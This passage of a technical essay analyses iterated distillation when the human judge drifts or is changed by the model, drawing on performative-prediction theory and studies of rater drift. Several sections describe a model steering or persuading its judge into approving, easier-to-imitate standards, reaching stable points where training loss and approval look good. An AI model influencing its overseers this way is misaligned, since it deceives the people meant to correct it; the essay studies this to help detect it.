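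*On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that imitate a supervisor who is still improving, such as a person getting used to the controls. It compares the robot with the final supervisor, although earlier versions of the supervisor provided the training labels. The total extra error across rounds is at most proportional to the total difference between the earlier supervisors and the final one, so the extra error per round tends to zero if the supervisor converges. A judge who gets stricter by half a point each round never converges. After 20 rounds, the average difference from the last judge is 4.75 points, and it keeps growing with more rounds.

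This proof covers plain imitation, where the supervisor doesn't consult the learner before answering. It doesn't account for the delay that builds up as old standards pass from each level of questions to the one above. In the experiments, the supervisor was an improving algorithm, not a person.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated distillation on five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 objects and has to say where a given object ends up after up to 63 shuffles. In the other four, it has to evaluate a variable at the end of a chain of definitions, add up a function over all the inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest route through a network of 64 points, or trace a point to the label on its cluster.

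The judge was a program that split every puzzle the same way. To find an object's position after 32 shuffles, it asked the model for the position after 16, then asked where an object in that position would be after 16 more. The program could work out a single shuffle itself by looking at the rule.

Even the program did only a small part of the judging, because the predictor (the second model, which imitates the judge's moves) produced most of the training data. The program answered from 6,000 queries (for the chains of definitions) to 24,000 (for the shortest routes), while a model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated distillation solved all five puzzles, with slightly more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks will need many more queries, because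 the predictor would have to imitate a person instead of a short program.

The model learned in the order the theory predicts. It soon mastered two or three shuffles, which the judge could work out alone, and later mastered larger numbers. At each level, the amplified judge was slightly less accurate than the model one level down, because one final answer needs several correct subanswers. So distillation errors built up with depth, but not enough to prevent success.

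The shortest-route puzzle breaks the rule that subquestions should be smaller than the question. To find the first step of a route, the program asks the model that same question, gets a second suggestion by asking the model again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever looks closer to the destination. This works because the program compares the suggestions instead of copying one. The process can therefore answer a question that has no defined depth, if the judge reliably improves on what the model offers.

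Because the program never changed, the target moved only as the model improved. Two design choices would need to be reconsidered with a changing human judge. First, a predictor trained on transcripts from several months would imitate a blend of the judges from those months. Second, the amplified judge consulted an average of the model's versions over the last 1,000 batches of training, which seemed to make training more stable. With a changing judge, that average would bring in older standards, as the old copies in Bernstein and Dall'Anese's analysis do.

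### Later experiments over several rounds

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied human feedback to a tree of summarisation tasks. The model summarises short passages, then summarises groups of those summaries, until it has one summary of the whole book. Only the tasks at the bottom use the original text. If a lenient judge at that level lets the model leave out a minor character, a stricter judge higher up may never learn that the character existed. Changing judges between levels can therefore remove information as well as mix standards.

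Other experiments repeat the training but keep the teacher fixed or have no human judge. *Ask to Distill* (2026) ran three rounds in which a small model learned programming from a larger, fixed one. The second and third rounds together added only 0.44 percentage points to the small model's score. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after successive rounds. In both cases most of the gain came early, as one would expect if each round removes a share of the remaining difference. Neither experiment amplified a judge, so both are weak evidence about c.

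*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) comes closer to the case of a changing judge. It describes a chatbot that a company improved over many rounds, using human preferences collected in batches. As the batches accumulated, a model that predicts those preferences became more accurate on the combined data. Its accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.6% on one kind of conversation and from 57.3% to 65.0% on another. The paper concludes that labels from different periods stayed aligned. The figures make a complete reversal of taste unlikely, but extra data could raise the accuracy even if the judges had shifted a little. The combined test set also includes old labels, so a predictor that had learned a mixture of old and new standards would do well on it.

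### What earlier rounds leave in the network

So far we have treated a model as a table of answers and ignored how training produced it. In practice, a team can train a new network in each round or keep training the old one. If it keeps training the old one, earlier judges can affect the model through the network's existing weights as well as through the new training answers. H_2 might then influence M_10's answer to a question even when the unrolled recursion for that question leads only to H_9.

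Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that such traces can last. They trained networks to recognise photographs for 2,500 passes through the data. For the first 1,000 passes they tampered with the data, for example by giving every photograph a wrong label and gradually correcting the labels, and for the remaining 1,500 they used the correct data. By the end, the networks were almost as accurate on the training photographs as a network trained on correct data throughout, but they were still clearly worse on new photographs.

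Igl and colleagues fixed this by training a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers to the training photographs, without showing it the true labels. The fresh network did as well on new photographs as one with a clean history. They suggest that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned when these are good enough. In support, they found that moderately useful early features caused a marked drop in accuracy, while almost useless ones did little harm. If the same is true of human judges, a judge who changes slightly could have a more lasting effect on the model than one who changes completely. The damage doesn't require wrong labels, since one of the tampered datasets was labelled correctly and only started small.

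The 2018 experiment kept updating one network. Training a new network in each round would be safer when the judge changes, but it can't remove old standards from the training answers. A newly initialised M_10 would still count four acceptable items in the list of eight and accept two of them individually.

Continued training can also strengthen a habit from round to round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery or a superstitious belief in luck, and then trained each model on its predecessor's output. There was no judge, so the experiment isolates the copying step. When every round started from the original model, the trait usually stayed level or faded. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth round or later, which happened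 in only 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents. Amplification was also hard to reproduce in the runs that used chat replies. One case was repeated ten times with only the random numbers changed, and none of the repeats showed amplification.

Training on preferences gave different results. In each round, the model was trained to prefer the latest model's replies to the original model's. When training continued from the latest weights, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. In the one configuration where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second round.

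The bound above allows for distillation errors that always push in the same direction. These results suggest that such errors are more likely under continued preference training than when a fresh model imitates finished answers. The evidence is limited because Roe and colleagues used small datasets, asked only 12 test questions per trait, and had an AI model do the scoring.

Their findings seem to conflict with the theory in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues. As Roe and colleagues summarise it, the theory is that repeated training must amplify the biases a model starts with. The two could both be right, because a superstition that researchers add to a model isn't one of its original tendencies, so each restart would pull the model away from it. But each round would slightly strengthen a habit the original model already had, such as writing at length,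 and the judge would have to keep correcting it.

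## Checking for a stable result when the model's answers change the human

A judge who reads the model's answers all day may start to judge differently because of them. The next model learns from the changed judge, and its answers may change the judge again. Let J stand for whatever working with a model does to a person, and suppose for now that only the latest model matters:

H_n = J(M_n)

The process can't settle until model and judge both settle. A stable pair is a model M* and a judge H* that satisfy two equations:

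M* = Amplify^(H*)(M*) and H* = J(M*)

The first equation means that M* is the HCH of the judge H*, and the second means that a person who works with M* keeps judging as H* does.

### A condition for exactly one stable pair

Take two models whose answers differ by at most D points, and run one round with each. The new models can differ for two reasons. One is that the judge read different subanswers. With the same judge, this leaves a difference of at most cD, where c is the contraction factor. The other is that the two models have produced two different judges. Suppose that each point of difference between the models shifts the judge's standards by at most a points, and that each point of shift in the standards changes the final answers by at most b points. The second reason then adds at most abD. Writing k for a × b, the difference after one round is at most

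(c + k)D

If c + k is below 1, the difference between any two starting models shrinks in every round. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable pair, and the process approaches it from any start. For example, if a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, then k = 0.3 and at most 80% of any difference remains after each round. Imperfect distillation leaves the model at most ε/(1 − c − k) from the stable answers. With ε = 0.5, this limit is 2.5 points, compared with 1 point if the model had no influence on the judge.

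When the model's answers change the judge, well-founded questions no longer guarantee a single result. The earlier proof began with questions that the judge answers without consulting the model. But a judge who checks log files unaided may have learned from last week's model answers to treat a certain kind of entry as harmless. The model then affects the answers even at the bottom of the tree, so d + 1 rounds may not remove a bad start or a "universal answer".

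### One rating, four outcomes

Suppose the answer is a single rating, x. The judge contributes 1 point from his own evidence and adds half of the model's rating, so c = 0.5. The model's influence on his standards adds another k points for each point of the model's rating:

x_(n+1) = 1 + (0.5 + k)x_n, starting from x_0 = 0

| k | First ratings | Fixed point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 | Settles at 2 |
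| 0.3 | 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 | 5 | Settles at 5 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | None | Grows by 1 every round |
| −1.6 | 0, 1, −0.1, 1.11 | About 0.48 | Swings further away each time |

A modest influence of k = 0.3 raises the final rating from 2 to 5, because each rise in the model's rating leads to another. At k = 0.5 there is no fixed point, because it would have to satisfy x = 1 + x. When k is negative, the judge marks down whatever the model praises. At k = −1.6 he overcorrects, and each rating lands on the opposite side of the fixed point from the last one, 1.1 times as far away.

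The general condition uses absolute values, so −1.6 counts as 1.6. This makes it too strict in some cases. With k = −0.8, the absolute values add up to 1.3, which fails the condition, but the two effects partly cancel and the rating still settles at about 0.77.

Real rating scales have a minimum and a maximum, which can hide a failure to converge. On a scale from 0 to 10, the process with k = 0.5 climbs to 10 and stays there, and a team could easily mistake this for convergence. With k = −1.6, the rating alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

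### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when an organisation keeps retraining its model on the data that the previous model helped to produce. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that people generate once the model is in use. Each round of retraining chooses

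θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

rβ/γ < 1

Here r is the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit. The movement of the data is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature of the loss, so β/γ limits how far the best-fitting model moves when the data move. The condition requires people to react weakly enough that each retraining changes the model less than the last one did.

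For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is r < 1. The scalar example is one such case, with r = |0.5 + k|. The training answers depend on the model both because the judge consults it and because it has changed him, so r includes both c and k.

Retraining can fail to reach a stable result if the loss has no curvature, even when the model only weakly influences the data. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the best-fitting model is always at one end of its range, and a slight change in the data moves it to the other. Approval-based training may behave similarly. If the model learns only to propose the email that the judge rates highest, a tiny shift in his taste can reverse the choice between two nearly tied emails. A model trained to imitate his ratings under squared error changes only as much as the ratings do.

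### Stable is not the same as best

In another of their examples, a model predicts tosses of two biased coins, and its predictions affect the bias. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the model gives the first coin a 0.5 + θ chance of heads and the second 0.5 − θ, while the true chances are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25, where the predicted and true chances of heads for the first coin are both 0.75.

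A model with θ = 1/3 has a lower average squared error, about 0.183 instead of 0.1875, even though its predictions are wrong. It predicts 83% for the first coin, when the true figure is about 77%. The error falls because the predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe two ways to reduce the loss. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. In iterated distillation, steering would produce a judge who is easier to imitate. A judge who has come to answer "acceptable" to everything is perfectly predictable, so the model that is "best" in this theory because it has the lowest loss could be terrible for the people it serves.

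A single round of distillation doesn't reward steering the judge, because the judge has finished writing the answers before training starts. But the team can introduce such a reward, for instance by trying several versions of the process and keeping the one that ends with the highest approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing alignment techniques may reward questionable influence on people when their preferences can change.

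Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close when the influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. Otherwise, the gap can be large. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) gives an example in which the model's output affects both the average outcome and its spread. If each unit of output adds 0.5 to both, the stable model has twice the loss of the best one.

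Kabra and Patel also show that retraining on the same number of examples each round never settles exactly, because each new sample adds random error. Feedback makes the error larger by carrying part of it into later rounds. If 100 answers with a spread of 2 points determine each new rating, the typical error is 0.2 points without feedback. The typical error rises to 0.33 points when 80% of each change carries over to the next round.

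### A judge who remembers earlier models

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using a given model always produces the same data. This suits a judge poorly, because he remembers the models he worked with before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the new model. In their stable pair, much like M* and H*, the model is the best fit for the population's state and leaves that state unchanged.

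Their condition for convergence is stricter:

r(1 + β/γ) < 1

For squared error, r now has to be below 0.5 instead of 1. In one of the paper's examples, each outcome is 1 plus r times the previous outcome plus r times the new model's prediction. The new model has just learned to predict the previous outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2r times the previous one. With r = 0.6, the process is within the limit of 1 that applies without memory, but the steps between outcomes grow by 20% each round.

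Memory can also delay the effect of influence until after a team has stopped looking. Return to the rating example with k = 0.3, and suppose that the judge's habits, z, move only a twentieth of the way towards the latest model's rating in each round:

x_(n+1) = 1 + 0.5x_n + 0.3z_n

The only stable pair is still x = z = 5. Starting from zero, the rating reaches 2.15 in round 6, when it is rising by less than 0.1 per round. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, people in practice stop retraining once the updates fall below a chosen threshold. A team with a threshold of 0.1 would stop in round 6 and report a value close to 2, the constant judge's answer. If the team continued, the rating would pass 4 around round 60.

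Brown and colleagues found a milder version of this in a credit-scoring simulation. With weak or moderate influence, the model reached high accuracy long before it stopped changing.

Habits that change slowly do help a judge who overcorrects. If his habits move halfway towards the latest rating each round, the process with k = −1.6 now settles near 0.48, because he reacts to an average of past models rather than to the latest one alone.

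Brown and colleagues also study delayed retraining, in which the same model stays in use until the population has adjusted to it. In their simulations, this usually took fewer retrainings but more time overall. In distillation, the judge would get used to each model before his answers were collected. This may save training runs, but each model would have influenced the judge fully before he wrote anything.

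### Assumptions that fail for a human judge

The argument that differences shrink also applies to amplification, because it requires only distances between answers. The conditions on β and γ apply less well, because they concern the model's parameters and require a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. Two networks with very different parameters may also give identical answers. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) avoids the problem by analysing predictions directly, as in the tables of answers above.

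Smooth responses are more plausible for a large population than for one person. If thousands of borrowers each react at a slightly different interest rate, the total changes gradually, whereas a single judge with one cut-off changes his verdict all at once. Even for populations, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual restrictions on influence "patently false in practice". Doctors, for example, often treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome completely. With such a threshold, retraining can alternate between two models forever, and there may be no stable model.

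Brown and colleagues admit that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists, let alone to measure how sensitive it is. A team running iterated distillation has the same problem with J.

The most important difference from lending is that in iterated distillation, the judge's answer defines what is correct. Whether a borrower repays is a fact even if the bank's prediction affected it, so a bank can still count defaults after its model has changed its customers. A team whose model has changed its judge has no comparable outcome to count.

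### Results for strong influence

Several papers from 2026 address cases where the model's influence is too strong to meet the original condition. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, a problem with no known fast method. A stable pair may therefore exist with no practical way to reach it.

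Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by using a random mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture generated. Such a mixture always exists for the losses they consider, however people respond. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, but an equal mixture of 0.5 and a value just below it is very nearly stable. This is a weak kind of stability for a judge, because he would keep switching between two standards. The guarantee also assumes that he reacts only to the current model. The number of models to try grows with the number of parameters, which rules the method out for large networks.

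Hardt offers a more optimistic result, which assumes that each outcome is the sum of a part the model can't affect and a multiple of the model's own prediction, as in the rating example. A penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. With k = 0.5, the rating settles at 4 under one penalty and at 1 under a stronger one, so the number itself means little. But if the influence is equally strong for every item, the ranking of the items reflects only the part the model can't affect.

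A human judge probably relies on the model more for some questions than for others, which can change how the designs rank. Suppose the judge's own evidence contributes 2 points for one design and 1 point for another, and the judge adds 0.5 times the model's rating for the first and 0.8 times its rating for the second. Without a penalty, the first design's score settles at 4 and the second's at 5, so the second ranks higher even though the judge's own evidence favors the first. Hardt's result also requires a part of the judgement that the model doesn't affect. If the model's answers change how the judge reads his own evidence, there may be no such part.

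Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, come closest to the present problem. In their theory, users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on the choices, and the users' taste moves towards what the model produces. If training uses only these choices, every possible output has its own stable pair, in which the model produces nothing else and the users' taste matches it. Mixing in enough real data leaves a single stable pair. With a fixed taste, the proof needs

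(share of chosen outputs) × L_p < 1

where L_p measures how strongly the next model depends on the current one. With a changing taste, the condition becomes

(share of chosen outputs) × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_w measures how strongly the next model depends on taste. The 2 limits how strongly taste responds to the model, so 2L_w is a product of the same kind as k.

One test of this used an image generator and a simulated user. When the training data included no real images and the user initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes among the generated images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user preferred cats, the generator came to produce mostly cats. When 90% of the training images were real, both runs stayed close to an even mix of the ten kinds of picture.

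The experiment provides little evidence about changes in taste, because the simulated taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, and a user who never stopped preferring aeroplanes would also have ended up with aeroplanes. It does show that the condition was much stricter than it needed to be at the settings used. The proof guarantees stability only if fewer than one image in ten billion is generated, but the process was stable with one in ten.

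In *Value Dynamics*, a small project, a language model judge repeatedly chose which of a model's answers that model would train on next. As training changed the answers, the judge's choices favoured the trait under study more or less strongly than before. Chance also affected the outcome. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, the trait rose in some and fell in others.

### When the model has talked the judge round

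Suppose a judge thinks a transit design deserves 3 out of 10. His final rating is the average of his own view and the model's rating. If the model's rating is 6 or more, the model's arguments raise his own view to 8. A process that starts at 5 goes to 4, then 3.5, and settles at 3. One that starts at 6 goes to 7, then 7.5, and settles at 8.

Both results are stable pairs. In each, the model gives exactly the rating that the judge would give, so the training loss is zero, the judge fully approves and another round changes nothing. The ratings are the same whether the judge was right at the start and fell for a bad argument or the model pointed out a real benefit that he had missed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it.

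A falling training loss is no better evidence, because the loss measures the gap between the model and the current judge, and a change in either can shrink it. Suppose the model always answers 8, and the judge starts at 3 and moves halfway towards it each round. The gap shrinks from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, and the squared error from 25 to 6.25 to about 1.6, although the model has learned nothing. If the judge approves any rating within 2 points of his own, he rejects the model's answer twice and then accepts it, so approval rises too.

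The path to convergence also doesn't reveal whether the model influenced the judge. Hardt shows that, if the response stays constant, three successive models are enough to work out the feedback and predict where the process will settle. In the rating example with k = 0.3, the values 0, 1 and 1.8 give a multiplier of 0.8 and a final rating of 5. But this multiplier is the sum c + k, so a constant judge who gives the model's rating a weight of 0.8 produces the same sequence without any influence. HCH_0, the first judge's target, would answer 5 for the constant judge but 2 for the influenced judge.

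To tell these cases apart, a team needs to know how much the judge's answers to the same material have changed. If S is the largest such change since the first round, the stable model is at most S/(1 − c) from HCH_0, by the same reasoning as for a judge who changes between rounds. In the example, the influence has added 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points to the judge's answer, so the bound is 1.5/0.5 = 3 points, the full difference between 5 and 2. If S were 0.2, the model would be within 0.4 points of HCH_0, however persuasive its answers were.

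## Measuring how much the human has changed between rounds

Using the bound S/(1 − c) requires a value for S, the change in the judge's answers to the same material. S can't be measured from the training data, because each round has new questions and a new model, so the judge has no reason to see anything twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in the most widely used feedback datasets, too, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, happens to contain a few repeats. One person scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. A team that wants to compare round 20 with round 1 has to plan the repeats before round 1.

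### Asking the same question again

The team starts by setting aside some questions and saving everything the judge would read while answering them. These saved materials, called frozen items, include the model's subanswers because the next model's subanswers could change the judge's final answer. In the earlier transit example, the team uses a frozen item to obtain the 64, the rating that today's judge gave with last round's model.

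If the judge chooses his own subquestions, the team can keep a copy of the old model and let him consult it again. The team can then also see whether his subquestions have changed. If they have, he may read different subanswers, which makes a change in his final answer harder to interpret.

The frozen set should include many borderline cases. When the judge in the counting example raised his threshold from 5 to 6.5, his verdict changed only on the items of quality 5 and 6. A team that had frozen items 1, 2 and 8 would have found no change.

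The judge answers every frozen item in round 1. In later rounds, the team mixes some of them with the new items, in random order and under new labels, so that he can't tell which answers the team will compare. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats with two researchers, who marked whether uses of "rather than" in scientific papers annoyed them. Each batch repeated 40 of its early items later on. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which people labelled the same texts before and after their main work, which can show that they changed but not when.

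The same people have to judge each time. If a team replaces a lenient judge with a strict one, it will find a difference even if neither judge has changed.

Memory can also hide a real change, because a judge who recognises an item may repeat his old verdict. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers swapped. As an attention check, they also rated pairs of identical answers, giving them the top score 16 times out of 16 in the first round and 15 out of 16 in the second.

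Even a well-hidden item becomes familiar if the judge sees it in many rounds. The team could have him answer a large set of items in round 1 and repeat a different part of that set in each later round, so that he never sees an item more than twice.

### Separating drift from inconsistency

People contradict themselves even when their standards haven't changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. So a team that finds its judge has changed a third of his verdicts after two months might have found the same after three days.

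The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose the judge changes 20 of 100 yes/no verdicts. If 10 went from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, there is no sign of drift. If 17 went from yes to no and only 3 went the other way, the judge has probably become stricter. By McNemar's test, inconsistency alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 400 tries.

For ratings, the equivalent measure is the average signed change. The average absolute change mixes drift with inconsistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports average absolute changes of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but these figures would be the same whether the changes cancelled out or all went upwards.

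Some drift has no overall direction. A judge who begins to care more about cost and less about waiting times will raise some designs and lower others, and the average change may be zero. To catch this, the team should also repeat some items within a single round. If the random error in each rating has variance σ², the average squared difference between two sittings is 2σ² when the judge hasn't changed. When his real opinions have moved, it is 2σ² + D, where D is the average squared movement. Suppose the average squared difference is 8 within a round and 12 between rounds. Then D is 4, and his opinion of a typical item has moved by about 2 points. (The calculation is a derivation and comes from none of the works named here.)

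Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated items only within batches, and their figures show why repeats should also span longer gaps. Within batches, one researcher gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeated items and the other to 67. But between the main set and a later one, the share of uses in 2026 papers that the first researcher labeled annoying rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second researcher's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The later set contained different passages, judged alongside different neighbors, so it is unclear how much of the change was drift. Repeating some passages across both sets would have helped to separate drift from these differences.

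### Stricter verdicts on unchanged chatbots

Chatbot Arena has produced by far the largest body of data on changing judges. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. Some of the models were dated versions that their vendors describe as fixed, and the others had published weights. Each of the 2,231 pairs serves as its own baseline, so a change in the mix of models on the site can't by itself create a trend.

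For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, when the share rose by 1.91 points a month. Few pairs lasted the whole period, so the trend comes from many overlapping pairs that each cover part of it. Fourteen pairs collected at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

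Voters' relative judgments (which answer is better) were much steadier than their absolute ones (whether either is good enough). When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months of data from that year, the margin of error allows a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

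This steadiness has been shown only for 2024. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes. The share is also pooled across model pairs, so voters may have come to favor the stronger model more in some pairs and less in others.

To find out who had become stricter, Chen and colleagues made several comparisons, always for the same pairs of models:

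| Votes compared | Change in "both are bad" (points per month) |
|---|---|
| All votes | +1.71 |
| Same voter over at least a month | +1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 |
| First votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The rise remained when each voter served as their own baseline, so sceptics replacing easy-going early users can't alone explain it, although the comparison of the same voter on the same pair uses only 11,642 votes. People who first voted in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than people who first voted in 2023. Hiring a new judge may therefore not undo drift, because the new judge may already hold current standards.

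A voter could reject more answers because his standards have risen or because he notices more flaws. The votes can't show which, but either would be a change in H.

The prompts are the weak point, because Arena kept the models fixed while visitors wrote new questions each time. If visitors had started to ask harder questions, the same models would have failed more often even if the judges had not changed. The public data contain no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on recorded features such as the language, the length and a set of difficulty tags. Adjusting for these lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57, and for easy English prompts it is 1.30.

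They also calculated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to be linked to the trend to explain all of it. On the usual assumption, the link would have to be 36 times as strong as for the recorded features. If prompts could account for a tenth of the variation in votes, it would have to be 2.7 times as strong. Harder prompts therefore probably don't explain the whole rise, though they could explain some of it.

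The models and the website could also have changed in small ways. For example, a vendor can alter the hidden instructions given to a fixed model. Such a change is less likely for models whose answers stayed about the same length, and for those models the trend was 1.16 points a month. Within the periods between changes to the voting page, the trend was between 1.03 and 2.61 points a month, depending on how many of the changes the analysis counts.

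"The same voter" is also imprecise, because the site identifies voters by network address. People in one office may share an address, and one person may vote from several. The voters were volunteers who enjoyed comparing chatbots, and the data end in August 2024, so a paid judge may drift at a different rate.

Drift can also hide real progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 should have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Anyone who measured progress by the share of rejected answers would have concluded that the models had not improved, because stricter judging roughly cancelled out the gain from better models.

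### Correcting one model with votes on the others

If voters become stricter about every model by the same amount, the votes on some models can be used to correct the votes on another. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 unchanged models that had enough votes. For each model, they used only the pairs without it to estimate how much harsher the verdicts were in each month, then subtracted those amounts from the verdicts on the pairs that included it.

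Suppose "both are bad" rises from 15% to 22% for pairs that include a certain model, and by 6 points for the other unchanged pairs over the same months. The corrected rise is then 1 point.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the shift was mostly common to all the models.

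The correction works whatever the cause of the shift, so its success doesn't show that a change in the human judge caused it. Harder prompts would also have affected all the models at once, and the subtraction would have removed that effect too.

In iterated distillation, saved copies of early models could serve as the unchanged references. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference that also fixes the prompts and answers. They also suggest asking the judge for two verdicts on every pair, a forced choice between the answers and a separate judgement of whether they are acceptable. Whether to use such corrections in training is a separate decision.

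### One idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen of Duke University asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, with a median gap of 23 days. In each wave, a language model had written six of the ideas, and one came from a published paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the published paper was exactly the same in both waves. All the ideas had the same format and appeared in random order, and the researchers didn't know that one would return.

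Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system's scoring to match the first-wave ratings. The tuned system then picked six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 as before. As in iterated distillation, the same people were now judging a system that had learned from their earlier judgements.

The tuning seemed to have worked, because the second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first on a scale from 0 to 10. But the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points:

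0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

On this reckoning, the ideas hadn't improved at all and the researchers had become more generous. (Subtracting each researcher's own shift before averaging gives −0.156.)

The subtraction is reasonable, but the numbers in it are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The P value is 0.121, so chance alone would produce a shift at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The P value also depends on how outliers are handled. One rule removes three researchers and lowers it to 0.036, while several others remove one researcher and raise it to 0.226. The corrected gain is just as uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real improvement of 0.4 points is still possible.

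Much of the uncertainty comes from the researchers' inconsistency. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if people repeat their ratings exactly and about 0 if the two ratings are unrelated, was 0.586. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating has to move by about 4.4 points before we can be confident that their view has changed. Each researcher had only one frozen idea, so the correction subtracts a very noisy number from each person's result. The correction also assumes that the AI ideas would have drifted as much as the published one, which the researchers rated much higher.

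On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second wave had already appeared in the first, which left the tuned system little room to show an improvement. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it (P = 0.703). Excluding the repeated ideas therefore changes the estimated effect of the tuning from slightly negative to slightly positive, but neither estimate differs reliably from zero.

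The AI ideas that came back were frozen items too, by accident. A rough estimate of their average change, x, follows from the other figures. They made up about 46% of the ideas, and the remaining 54% gained 0.57 points:

0.46x + 0.54 × 0.57 = 0.29

This makes x about −0.03, so ratings of the roughly 175 repeated AI ideas did not drift upward, while ratings of the 63 published ones rose by 0.44. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned system probably favoured ideas that had scored well the first time, and a lucky high score tends to fall on a second rating. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their 168 repeated ratings rose by an average of 0.13 points, which isn't significant either. Altogether, the data are compatible with a small upward drift or none.

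The weights that the Duke researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities didn't change significantly. This fits the pattern on Arena, where the overall standard changed and the ranking stayed the same. However, a study too small to confirm a shift in the overall ratings could easily miss a shift in the weights. Arena's voters became harsher, while the Duke researchers became more generous if they changed at all, so a team can't rely on a correction measured on somebody else's judges.

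### How many repeats a team needs

A standard formula gives the number of repeated ratings, n, needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift at the usual 5% level:

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × spread / shift)²

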